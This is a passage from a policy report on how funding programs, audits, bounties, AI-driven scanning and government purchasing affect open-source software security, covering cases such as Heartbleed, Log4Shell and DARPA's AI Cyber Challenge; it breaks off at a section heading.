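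Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* argues that outdated systems are a deeper problem than the foundation's budget, and blames complacency and lazy administration. It is right about the budget, since ten more engineers at the foundation could not have updated a shop's server. Laziness is a less convincing explanation for all 758,000 addresses. A newer version of PHP can break an old website, and the person who wrote the site may have left years ago. A small business may also leave its server to a hosting company and never learn which version of PHP the server runs.

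Upgrading would cost far more than repairing PHP did. If each of the 758,000 addresses needed ten hours of work at $100 an hour, the bill would be $758 million. A public fund could hardly justify paying all of it, because the owners get most of the protection and can usually afford $1,000 each. But they don't bear all of the risk, since attackers can use a hacked website to steal its visitors' passwords.

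A few companies can protect many outdated sites at once. Cloudflare started filtering attacks at 3:02 UTC on October 21, more than ten hours before PHP released its patches. Site owners using Cloudflare did not need to install anything, though filters can miss new forms of an attack. A hosting company could upgrade thousands of customers together, or warn those whose sites the upgrade would break.

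Another option is to pay someone to write patches for the old versions. One patch for a popular old version could help hundreds of thousands of sites, and installing it would be much easier than moving to PHP 8. But it might encourage owners to stay on software with other unfixed flaws, and an owner who has not updated a server in five years may not install this patch either.

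## What funding programs for open-source security have achieved

PHP's developers got most of their extra help after other people had proved that one of its flaws was dangerous. Large donations to open-source security have also often come after a flaw was shown to be dangerous. The first big program followed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, and several current ones followed the Log4Shell flaw in 2021.

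### Heartbleed and the repair of OpenSSL

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library, that let attackers steal passwords and private keys over the internet. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that 24% to 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were exposed. OpenSSL was also the standard encryption library on Android phones. Yet the project had no full-time developers, received about $2,000 a year in donations and had a backlog of almost 1,500 unresolved issues.

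Within weeks the Linux Foundation launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative to let companies jointly fund software they all relied on. According to OpenForum Europe, 19 companies initially promised almost $4 million. Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported that the total had reached $5.4 million by May 30. The first money went to OpenSSL, to OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, and to the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in sync.

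The Core Infrastructure Initiative paid two people to work full time on OpenSSL for three years and funded an audit. Donations paid for two more developers. The Initiative also supported the team's first in-person meeting, where members drafted a security policy, a coding style guide and a release plan.

OpenSSL's developers had been reporting about four vulnerabilities a year, but from 2014 to 2016 they reported 91 in total. Only five of those were in code written after Heartbleed, so nearly all the rest had been there already. Code changes rose from about 46 a month to about 169. The team deleted more than 300 old files, some of which supported insecure ways of connecting, and the number of automated tests grew from 42 to 152. From 2017 to 2019 the project reported about seven vulnerabilities a year, and they were less severe on average.

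Walden compared OpenSSL only with its own past, so the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of sudden fame. Before Heartbleed, 51 people had contributed code. In the five and a half years afterwards 554 did, and the Initiative paid almost none of them. But 331 of the newcomers made only one change each, and one-off volunteers seldom reorganize half a million lines of code. The main cleanup began in February 2015, ten months after Heartbleed, once the project had a larger team and agreed rules, and this timing suggests that the paid developers mattered.

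The audit seems to have contributed less. Auditors examined a new version in 2016, after much of the cleanup was done, and OpenSSL credits them with a discovery in only one of its published vulnerability reports.

Google, meanwhile, made its own copy of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL, for Android and Chrome. Like the cloud company in the earlier example, Google could afford to protect itself, but its copy did little for a bank that still used the original.

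### Why the money ran out

OpenSSL (2023) said its team always knew the Initiative's support would be temporary. Donations from other sponsors varied from year to year, so they helped with equipment but were too unpredictable to pay salaries. Companies probably also had less reason to give once their customers stopped asking about Heartbleed.

Since 2020 OpenSSL has earned most of its income from support contracts. By August 2023 it had just over 70 contracts, which paid for eight full-time workers, four times as many as the Initiative had funded. Some customers wanted fixes for old versions. Others needed to show that their products met a US government standard for cryptography, and OpenSSL let them use its certificate under their own brand.

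Olson described this arrangement, in which a group pays for a public good by selling its members something they want for themselves. It suits an encryption library whose customers need certificates and technical help. The maintainers of an image decoder may have nothing similar to sell, because the companies that use it never need their help.

### What Log4Shell changed

Log4j is a free tool that programs use to keep a record of what they do. In November 2021 a researcher told its volunteer maintainers about a flaw, later known as Log4Shell, that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Ellis and Bollampalli recount in *Bug Bounties and FOSS* that the flaw had been there since 2013. Writing the patch was easier than getting it installed everywhere, because Log4j was inside tens of thousands of other software packages and most companies did not know whether they were using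 it.

The Core Infrastructure Initiative started with programs that were widely known to be critical. Log4Shell later showed that a flaw in an ordinary logging tool could be as dangerous as one in an encryption library. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that volunteer projects lacked the resources to follow recognized security practices and get expert audits.

Governments and companies then began funding open source more systematically. The White House met with technology companies in January 2022. A month later, Google and Microsoft gave $5 million to start Alpha-Omega, according to its *Reports*. Germany launched its Sovereign Tech Fund the same year. Both programs pay for routine upkeep as well as repairs after an emergency.

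### Alpha-Omega and its resident engineers

Alpha-Omega is part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which belongs to the Linux Foundation. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The average grant was about $290,000, enough to employ one engineer for nearly a year and a half at $100 an hour.

Much of the money pays for engineers in residence, who work inside an organization rather than visiting for a few weeks like auditors. In 2024 Alpha-Omega helped staff security teams at ten organizations, including those behind Python and RubyGems, the service that distributes Ruby software. Other grants pay for audits or for better tools for releasing software.

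One result was a safer way to publish Rust software. Developers often prove who they are with a long-lived secret code, and a thief who copies it can publish a malicious version in their name. With trusted publishing, the developer's system gets a new, short-lived credential for each release. The Rust Foundation introduced this on its package registry in 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report 2025 Q3* (2025). Any project that uses the registry can now adopt this protection, which scanning code for flaws would not have provided.

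The donors have a say in which projects get help. AWS, Amazon's cloud business and a major donor, says companies work with maintainers and others to direct money to the most critical projects. Organizations can also apply.

Alpha-Omega's grants have paid for many useful things, but the program has not compared the recipients with similar projects that got nothing. Co-founder Michael Winser's statement that its work had "proven that targeted investment works" is therefore too strong. Even the spending figures are uncertain. For 2024, OpenSSF reported nearly $6 million in grants and Alpha-Omega reported nearly $4.5 million, in otherwise almost identical announcements.

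In March 2026 seven companies promised $12.5 million, to be managed by Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which is a large sum by these standards. At $100 an hour it would pay for 125,000 hours of work. Anthropic had reported 4,458 findings with no known patch by November, and reviewing and repairing them at 20 hours each would take about 89,000 hours. The money could in principle pay for clearing that backlog, although maintainers have other reports to deal with. It is harder to find engineers who know the code and whose patches the maintainers will accept. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in the funding announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", and that maintainers needed people to help them sort the reports.

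### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

The German government's fund became the Sovereign Tech Agency in November 2024. Its contracts for maintenance and development work start at €50,000, have no upper limit and last 6 to 24 months. It looks for components that other software needs or that make digital networks possible. The fund has supported 187 projects. If each had one contract, it has committed at least €9.35 million, and probably much more. The agency also paid for PHP's 2024 audit and has separate programs to pay individual developers and look for vulnerabilities.

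Much of the work is unglamorous. For example, the fund paid curl's developers to work through 122 known bugs, and it paid for better tools for Fortran, an old programming language that weather forecasters still depend on.

*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026), a study by a data scientist at the agency, provides the best evidence on what such contracts achieve. It covers 12 code repositories from four of the first projects the fund supported. Domenech Burin matched them with 62 unfunded repositories that had similar numbers of users, then used the unfunded ones to predict how active the funded ones would have been without the money. The estimated effect of funding is the difference between the predicted and actual activity.

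The study measures each gap, δ, on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a percentage as

(e^δ − 1) × 100

For changes to the code, δ was 0.89, an increase of 144%. The table gives the other results. Its last column is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if funding had made no difference.

| Activity per quarter | Estimated effect of funding | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
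| Changes to the code | +144% | 0.6% |
| Changes proposed | +138% | 3.8% |
| Proposed changes accepted | +175% | 4.0% |
| New issues opened | +249% | 0.01% |
| Issues closed | +127% | 15.6% |
| Contributors | +3% | 93.5% |
| New releases | −48% | 5.9% |

The money apparently got existing developers to do much more work but did not attract new ones. Domenech Burin found no evidence that it helped projects clear their backlogs, but the estimate for closed issues is large and positive, so the data may be too noisy to show an improvement. The possible fall in releases deserves more attention than it gets in the study, because users benefit from a fix only after a release, though it may mean only that the projects put more changes into each release.

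These results are imprecise, and four early projects may not represent all 187. The matching also left differences in popularity between the two groups. A better comparison would use projects that the agency shortlisted but could not afford to fund. However, those projects had not agreed to let researchers use their data. The main limitation is that the study measures activity. A developer can make one repair in a single change or in ten, so a hospital cannot tell from the number of changes whether it is safer.

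### Audits and continuous testing

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) is a nonprofit that brings together projects, security firms and organizations willing to pay for audits. In 2025 it worked with 10 funders and published 24 audits, according to OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report*. The year's work produced 231 findings that affected security, roughly ten per audit.

Audits are most useful before a release. OSTIF arranged an audit of OpenSSL 1.1.1 that focused on its new support for an updated encryption standard. The auditors found two flaws that could have let attackers knock servers offline, and the developers fixed both before publishing the new version, so nobody had to install an emergency update. More recently, Alpha-Omega and OSTIF arranged an audit of another encryption library, Mbed TLS, while its developers were reorganizing it for a new version.

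However, an audit covers only the parts of a program that the budget allows, and it doesn't cover later changes. PHP's audit, for example, left out much of the code.

Google's OSS-Fuzz avoids part of this problem by fuzzing projects continuously at Google's expense. Of 177 vulnerabilities OpenSSL had published by the end of 2019, only 16 have a recorded discovery technique. All 16 are credited to fuzzing, nine of them to OSS-Fuzz. This is good evidence that OSS-Fuzz found real flaws in a well-studied library, but its share of the total is unknown because the technique is missing from the other 161 records.

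Fuzzing mainly catches mistakes that make a program crash or misuse memory, and it can miss even those, as the old flaw in FFmpeg showed. But once written, fuzz tests can catch new mistakes soon after a developer makes them, which a single audit can't do.

### Training and bounties

The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund gives maintainers money and security training. Its first two sessions included 125 maintainers from 71 projects that GitHub considered important or fast-growing. According to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*, the maintainers fixed more than 1,100 vulnerabilities flagged by GitHub's code checker but published just over 50 CVEs. Many of the 1,100 may therefore have been minor, or in code that no user had yet installed.

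The maintainers also dealt with 176 leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys left in public code. This may have been some of the most valuable work, because a maintainer can cancel a leaked key immediately, without users having to install anything. GitHub also counts it as a success that 80% of the projects turned on three or more of its security features, though this figure measures use of its products as much as security. GitHub has since promised the fund another $5.5 million in cash and cloud credits, according to daily.dev, a site that summarizes news for developers.

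Bounties pay people outside a project for each flaw they find. Meshed Insights' *Are bug bounty programs good for Open Source?* (2022) objects that none of this money goes to the project, which may have nobody able to fix the flaws. One answer is to pay only once a patch exists, as does huntr, a bounty platform whose maintainers were studied by Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024). This gives the finder a reason to help fix the flaw, but the maintainer still has to review the patch, usually without pay.

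Drawing on 62 interviews with maintainers and people involved in bounties, Ellis and Bollampalli conclude that bounties can help mature projects but should come last, after a project has enough maintainers. A bounty can attract more reports than a weak project can handle. This conclusion suits their publisher, the Sovereign Tech Agency, which mostly funds maintenance. But curl's decision to stop paying bounties supports the conclusion.

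### What each approach costs

The Core Infrastructure Initiative did not disclose how much it gave each project, according to eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*. At $100 an hour, two developers would have cost $1.2 million over three years. The table's rough comparisons use that estimate and the earlier assumptions of four hours for each review and 16 for each repair.

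| What the money pays for | Cost per flaw | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| curl's bounties | $1,100 found | Review and repair |
| curl's bounties, plus review and repair | $5,400 repaired | Running the program |
| Two OpenSSL developers | $13,200 repaired | Work by volunteers and other paid developers |
| One thorough AI search at Mythos 5.2's price, plus review and repair | $2,200 repaired | Finding people to do the work |

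The cost of a bug bounty program includes maintainers' time as well as the bounties. Only about 15% of the reports curl received recently described real vulnerabilities, so the time spent reviewing enough reports to find one costs more than the bounty. That percentage may have been higher in earlier years, before AI tools could write the reports.

The OpenSSL developers look expensive because the calculation attributes the full cost of their work to 91 repairs. They also helped to write tests, policies and simpler code, which probably prevented an unknown number of flaws. AI has made searching for flaws much cheaper than it was in 2014, so funders now have less reason to pay people to search and more reason to pay them for the work that comes after a flaw is found.

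### Why the number of flaws is a poor measure

A project can report few vulnerabilities because it has few or because nobody has searched for them. OpenSSL looked safer in 2013 than in 2015 because few people were looking for its flaws in 2013. Programs also count different things. OSTIF counted 231 "findings with security impact" from 2025, while daily.dev reports that OpenSSF completed more than 60 audits that year and fixed 52 vulnerabilities. Rather than reflecting better auditors, OSTIF's higher total probably includes weaknesses that OpenSSF would not call vulnerabilities.

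A better measure is the harm that a repair prevents:

chance of an attack × loss from the attack × share of users who install the patch

A program that reports more repaired flaws may have prevented smaller losses. Suppose one program repairs 100 flaws, each with a 1% chance of leading to an attack that would cost $1 million, and another repairs a single flaw with a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in losses. If everyone installs the patches, the first program prevents $1 million in expected losses and the second prevents $100 million.

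Funders can't know these chances in advance, but they could better estimate the protection people received by recording the severity that maintainers assign, the time from report to release and the share of users who update, as well as the number of flaws. The programs' annual results rarely include any of these three figures.

### Whether funded projects are more secure

Few researchers have compared funded projects with unfunded ones. The Atlantic Council's *O$$ security* (2024) looked at the 1,000 most popular packages in each of Python and JavaScript. It used an automated score from 0 to 10 for good security practices, such as reviewing changes and signing releases. Python projects with certain kinds of funding scored about a point higher on average than those with no funding. JavaScript results were more mixed, and sponsorship of individual developers seemed to make little difference.

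Well-run projects may be better at attracting money, which makes it hard to tell whether funding improves security. A study by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, offers some evidence that the money comes before the improvement. Over 20 months, the security scores of 26 projects it supported rose, while those of other projects stayed flat or fell. But Tidelift had paid the maintainers specifically to improve their scores, and a project could pass one of the checks by adding a security policy file with the right name, even if nobody followed the policy.

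A stronger test would be fairly cheap. Suppose a program has 40 good applicants and money for 20. It could pick the 20 by lottery and ask all 40 for permission to use their data, which would solve the problem that Domenech Burin faced. A year later, it could run the same AI search on all 40 and compare the number of serious flaws. Every project would get equally thorough scrutiny, so none could look safer merely because nobody had searched it. At $30 to $150 per search, even several searches of each project would cost little compared with the grants. Some applicants would resent a lottery, but half would go unfunded under any method.

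### Whether payment displaces volunteers

The best evidence that bounties can discourage volunteers comes from Python. In November 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and the bounty company HackerOne began rewarding outsiders who found security flaws in several open-source projects. Python's maintainers did not claim the rewards because of the conflict of interest. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) compared 75 of those maintainers from 2012 to 2019 with 75 similar maintainers of Java, which was not in the program.

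After the bounties began, Python's maintainers filed 48% fewer bug reports than expected from the comparison with Java. They also filed 38% fewer proposals for improvements, which the bounties did not cover, and contributed fewer changes to the code. Zhou and colleagues suggest that maintainers learn how to improve a program by looking for its bugs, so they learn less when outsiders do the looking.

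Part of the decline may have occurred because there were fewer bugs to report. Reports prompted by Python's automatic testing system also fell, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of this. That is some evidence, but they counted reports that mentioned the system, so the number would also fall if maintainers stopped filing reports. Java may have differed from Python in other ways, although the results were similar when the comparison group was maintainers of add-on Python libraries.

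Personal donations can also change what developers do. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studied GitHub Sponsors, which lets people pay developers directly. After receiving money, developers started fewer new projects and did less community work, regardless of the amount, but they did not write less code. Starting fewer projects may not harm security, but doing less community work could matter more if it means fewer people review other people's changes.

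Neither study examined salaries or maintenance contracts, for which the evidence is more encouraging. OpenSSL attracted far more contributors after it began to employ developers, and the German contracts did not detectably change the number of contributors. Free AI scans seem closer to bounties, since outsiders do the searching. Maintainers who stop looking for bugs themselves may gradually become less familiar with their code.

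### Famous projects and short grants

Funding programs often support the same projects. The Sovereign Tech Agency has funded curl, OpenAI's Patch the Planet has sent it engineers, and the bounty program that covered Python has covered it too. Python has also had help from the other two and from Alpha-Omega. Both projects are very widely used, so the first few grants were probably worthwhile. But each further round of work on the same code tends to remove less risk, and a small library used in millions of routers may not have had any such work yet.

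The way programs choose projects encourages this. Download counts are easy to obtain, but they don't show whether a package is used in a game or a ventilator. The Atlantic Council notes that when programs invite applications, the projects most in need may have nobody with time to apply. The German fund's support for Fortran is a useful exception, because few companies seek publicity by sponsoring a language from the 1950s.

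Short grants are a separate problem. Tidelift studied the projects of 26 maintainers, and for 55% of those projects the maintainers were neutral about continuing the security work without payment or unlikely to do so. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) advises funders to combine money for security with money for general maintenance. A program with a fixed budget that follows this advice has to help fewer projects for longer. The $12.5 million promised in March could employ about 60 engineers for one year or 12 for five. The larger team would clear more of today's reports, but new engineers need time to become useful. OpenSSL's main cleanup began ten months after Heartbleed, so a six-month grant might have run out before the work started.

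## Publicly funded computing and scanning

Most of the grants described so far pay people to look after particular projects. A government could instead fund one service that searches hundreds of projects for flaws and helps their maintainers fix them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested much of the technology for this in a contest that ended in 2025, but no government appears to run such a service at full scale.

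### What the service would do

| Step | What it needs | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose projects | Knowledge of which components critical equipment contains | A government agency, with hospitals, utilities and other operators |
| Obtain computing and a model | Public computers, or a contract with an AI company | A public computing center or a purchasing agency |
| Scan | Engineers who keep the system running | A nonprofit or a contractor |
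| Review findings | People who can confirm a flaw and know each project's rules | Security firms |
| Send patches | Maintainers with time to judge them | Maintainers and engineers paid to help them |
| Retest | The original attack, rerun on the repaired code | The scanning system, with a person checking failures |

A government has an advantage at the first step because it can ask power companies and hospitals what their equipment contains. Their answers might reveal an old image decoder that download counts would miss. Retesting matters because a patch can block one attack without removing the flaw. The service could also keep each attack as a permanent test to catch any later change that brings the flaw back.

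Suppose the service searches 1,000 projects in its first year, and each search costs $6,400 and finds 36 real flaws, as in the earlier example. Scanning would cost $6.4 million. Review and repair would take 736,000 hours, the work of about 370 full-time people, and cost $73.6 million at $100 an hour. A government that donated all the computing would therefore cover 8% of the $80 million total. Many libraries are smaller than OpenBSD and would cost less, but the proportions might be similar.

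### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws without human help. The SQLite flaw that Meserole mentioned to Congress was found during this contest. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a study of the contest, that 42 teams competed and seven reached the final, where each could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

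The organizers listed open-source projects that mattered to infrastructure and health care, then planted flaws in copies of the code. Over about 143 hours, they sent the teams' systems 53 tasks. Some covered a whole program, as a scan before a release would, and others covered only a recent change. A team could earn up to six points for a patch and up to two for proving that a flaw existed, so finding flaws without fixing them was a poor strategy. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score.

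In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. The winner, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, received $4 million. Prizes over the two years exceeded DARPA's stated total of $29 million, which is about 80 times what the finalists spent on computing and models in the final. Most of the prize money therefore rewarded building tools, and relatively little public money was spent on running them.

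The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that outside testers reproduced 27 problems, but that some did not count as security flaws under the projects' own rules. For example, Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect any type of error when it processes a file, so a file that merely causes an error does not count as a vulnerability there. Whoever runs a public scanner would need to read such rules before contacting anyone.

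### What the contest cost

DARPA gave an average cost of about $152 per task, which looks very cheap beside a bug bounty but may count duplicates or leave out some of the spending. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as one successful proof, patch, check of a report or set of linked findings, and puts total spending in the final at $359,000. At $152 each, that would buy about 2,360 successes, but given the minimum points for each kind of success, the final scores allow fewer than 700.

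Dividing the $359,000 by the 72 different flaws that DARPA counted, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per flaw found. A single service might spend less per flaw, because here seven systems searched the same code. But the figure leaves out the cost of the engineers who built the systems and the people who checked the real findings.

Reliability mattered as much as clever design in the final. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic methods would have finished in the top three. One finalist produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. In a public service, a failure like that could waste a month's budget or overwhelm a maintainer with identical reports.

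The headline figures overstate how dependable the patches were. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents a proof of each planted flaw and asked them to fix it. People then checked the patches that had passed every automatic test and rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but put the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Checking the 110 patches took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes each.

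Those agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models probably make fewer such mistakes. But *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports a similar problem in a larger set of 630 AI-written patches. Between 20% and 40% were wrong despite passing the automatic tests. At that error rate, if a service sent out 1,000 patches without a human check, volunteers would have to catch 200 to 400 bad ones.

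### What people have used since

The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, which makes the tools public goods. Many depended on the cloud setup built for the contest, so an ordinary maintainer could not easily run them. The winner, Team Atlanta, led work on OSS-CRS, a framework that runs such systems on other computers, combines several of them and caps their spending. The framework joined the Open Source Security Foundation in April 2026.

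DARPA and ARPA-H offered the finalists another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 per flaw, although the work may have cost more or less than that.

Some teams have continued. Woeste reports that one system, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and that the projects have patched 36 of them. That is a much higher share than projects have patched from Anthropic's reports, perhaps because a few dozen reports spread over 26 projects are easier to handle than thousands.

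Infrastructure operators have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, the third-placed team, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with the US health department on medical devices. Free software did not remove any of these obstacles, so a public service would need people to visit operators such as water companies and help them use the results.

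### Owning computers or buying the use of a model

"Public computing" can mean that a government owns the machines or that it pays an AI company to use its model. Owning a supercomputer does not give a government access to Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber, because the developers keep those models on servers they control. To use them, a public scanning service would have to apply for approval and buy tokens like any other customer, unless a developer agreed to install a copy at a government site.

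A government can run an open-weight model on its own machines without anyone's approval. Such models trail the best restricted ones by some months, so a public scanner that used one might miss flaws that an attacker with a newer model could find. But no one else could switch the scanner off, whereas the US export controls of June 2026 would have stopped a European service that relied on Anthropic's newest models.

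A letter on open-weight models that Microsoft (2026) published adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open models let many teams look for flaws. Microsoft rents out computers for running open models, so it gains if they succeed, but the June episode supports the letter's argument. A sensible public scanner might use open models for routine checks and buy access to restricted ones for the few programs where a missed flaw would do the most harm.

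Publicly funded computers can also do work that needs no AI model. DARPA's finalists spent $359,000, of which only $82,000 went to language models. Most of the rest paid for cloud computers, which did work such as compiling programs and feeding them altered inputs. Newer systems may spend a larger share on models, but somebody still has to run the tests that confirm a flaw or a repair.

Several governments already provide shared computing for AI. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024 and serves mainly researchers and teachers, who apply with a project. The European Union's AI factories offer time on public supercomputers to researchers, start-ups and small companies, and Britain has an AI Research Resource that includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. These programs were designed for research and business innovation, so they would suit a university team studying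 automatic repair better than a volunteer who needs a scan after every release.

A scanning service would also need different rules from a research program. It would need some computing capacity all year, since a software project cannot wait for the next application round when an attack begins. Its staff would need permission to build exploits on the machines, which the operator of a shared supercomputer may not want to give. Staff would also have to keep findings secret until a patch was ready, while research programs usually encourage people to publish.

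### Operation Patchlight

In August 2025, the think tank IFP proposed a far larger effort, Operation Patchlight, which would spend $2.4 billion of government, charitable and company money over three years. AI companies would also contribute free or cheap use of their models.

| Purpose | Proposed amount |
|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws in open-source code | $100 million in late 2025, $300 million in 2026, $1 billion in 2027 |
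| Grants for AI tools that help infrastructure operators defend themselves | $1 billion |
| Free or cheap AI for software that those operators use, from AI companies | At least $1 billion a year for five years |

Under IFP's proposal, nonprofits such as Alpha-Omega, rather than a government scanning center, would choose the projects, run long searches and pay people to check the findings and patches. The White House would persuade AI companies to give maintainers early access to new models, perhaps in return for faster approval of data centers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would oversee a simple process for approving companies and nonprofits that make software for infrastructure operators. Once approved, they could use the free or cheap AI in that software, even if they had not received a grant to build it.

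More than 40% of the $2.4 billion would go to tools for the people who install updates. IFP cites an average of 491 days for critical security updates to reach hospital equipment, so even a perfect scanner would leave hospitals exposed for more than a year. IFP wants an AI assistant that suggests how to adapt a hospital's other software when a patch would conflict with it. This seems a good use of public money, because hospitals are too scattered and short of funds to attract many makers of such tools.

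The money for open-source code would be harder to spend well. The $1 billion for 2027 is about 50 times what Alpha-Omega had granted in total by March 2026, and at $100 an hour it would pay about 5,000 people for a year. IFP argues that a large commitment would attract new talent and that half-measures would get lost. The money may attract new talent, but new engineers need months to learn a codebase, and maintainers have to trust them before accepting difficult patches. Raising the budget to $1 billion over five years would probably get more flaws fixed than raising it over two. IFP says its plan would work at other funding levels, so it could still work with a slower start.

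No government appears to have adopted the plan, and IFP says the projects in its series "need people to build them". Parts of it have happened separately. AI companies have offered defenders more than $1.1 billion in subsidized use and support, roughly what IFP wanted from them in one year. Funding for labor is much further behind. The $12.5 million that seven companies promised to open-source security in March is about 4% of what IFP proposed for 2026. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, CSIS, another US think tank, also asks Congress to fund nonprofits that diagnose and patch flaws.

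### Who could run a public scanner

Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, is the closest thing the United States has to a public scanner. The executive order behind it covers discovering flaws as well as coordinating other people's scans, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). But when CISA described the clearinghouse in August, it mentioned only receiving reports, checking them and removing duplicates.

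Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the center at Carnegie Mellon University that would handle the reports had too few analysts. Reports could wait for weeks or months, according to the article. CISA has since taken over the reporting system, but changing the system does not add analysts. Moussouris also doubted that the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, had the trust of researchers and maintainers that CISA and the Carnegie Mellon center had built over decades.

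Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, which sells AI code security, saw no need for a new government body and wanted CISA restaffed instead. Private companies are finding plenty of flaws, but they have less reason to search libraries that no paying customer has asked about. A public scanner could concentrate on those.

A nonprofit with a government contract may be the best operator. Alpha-Omega and OSTIF already know many maintainers and could start sooner than a new agency. The government would fund the work, specify which kinds of equipment matter most, and check the results. But AI companies and cloud providers also fund Alpha-Omega, so the contract would have to stop donors from steering public scans toward their own products.

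Any operator would hold a list of unpatched flaws in critical software. Moussouris called such a collection "a juicy target for adversaries". The operator could reduce the risk by sending each finding to the maintainers as soon as a reviewer confirmed it, storing exploits on machines with no internet connection, and deleting them once a patch was released. It could also scan only as fast as maintainers can fix the flaws, which would keep the list short.

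### When the government also wants the flaws

Daniel and Healey (2026) explain in *After the Flood* that most governments use software flaws to spy or to disrupt their adversaries. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does much of this work and also helps defend American systems. Inside Privacy reports that the executive order told the Treasury to set up Gold Eagle in consultation with the defense secretary, who would act through the NSA's director. A maintainer may reasonably ask whether the agency could use a flaw before a patch exists.

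The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal the flaws it finds. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board of officials from intelligence, defense and civilian departments. They consider how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is to spies and police, and how keeping it secret might affect American companies and foreign relations. If they cannot agree, they vote. If they keep a flaw secret, they reconsider it at least once a year.

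The charter favors disclosure in most cases, but the public cannot check individual decisions. An agreement with a foreign government or a contractor can also prevent disclosure. The NSA, which has a stake in many of the decisions, runs the board's secretariat.

AI strains this process, and Daniel and Healey want the government to change it. Outside firms confirmed about 6,000 of the flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source software by November. A board that spent 15 minutes on each would need 1,500 hours, and attackers could find the same flaws in that time.

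AI could make the government either more or less willing to disclose the flaws it finds. If several teams with similar models are likely to find a flaw within weeks, keeping it secret gains little and leaves the public exposed. But Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, describes how faster discovery could leave spies with fewer usable flaws. Each remaining flaw would then be worth more to them, and they might resist disclosure more strongly. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) also describes growing tension between governments' offensive and defensive interests.

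A public scanner should therefore stay out of the process. The charter already exempts flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. Congress could extend that exemption to every flaw found by a publicly funded scan and require the operator to tell the maintainers within, say, seven days of confirming it. A law would be safer than a policy, which a later president could change in secret. The maintainers could still keep the flaw private while they wrote the patch.

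The law should also bar intelligence agencies from seeing findings before the maintainers do, and from asking the operator to delay a report or skip a project. To make cheating harder, the operator could publish a hash of each finding on the day of discovery, as Anthropic does, and later reveal when it told the maintainers. An independent auditor would also need access to the scanning logs, because the operator could avoid publishing a hash by never recording the finding.

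These safeguards would ensure that maintainers who accept free scans don't give the NSA flaws it hasn't found itself, though the agency could still search the same public code with its own models. Without that assurance, many maintainers outside the United States, whose programs also run in American hospitals, would probably refuse the scans.

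## Government purchasing and rules about who pays

A government that doesn't run its own scanner can buy protection from companies and nonprofits, or make rules that shift the cost to businesses that profit from shared software. Taxpayers pay for the purchases, while companies and their customers pay most of the cost under the rules.

### Four ways to buy protection

The main difference between the four is who loses money if the work turns out to be harder or less useful than expected.

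| What the government buys | Who bears the main risk | How a supplier could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk access to AI tools | The government, if few people use them | Count sign-ups as success, or start with a low price and raise it later |
| Engineers' time to scan and repair shared code | The government, if the work takes longer than planned | Work slowly, or choose familiar projects |
| Patches that maintainers accept | The supplier, if flaws are hard to fix or maintainers don't respond | Fix only easy flaws, or split one repair into several |
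| A tool that doesn't exist yet, with a promise to buy it if it works | The developer, if the tool fails | Build the tool to pass the test and do little else |

### Bulk access for utilities and local governments

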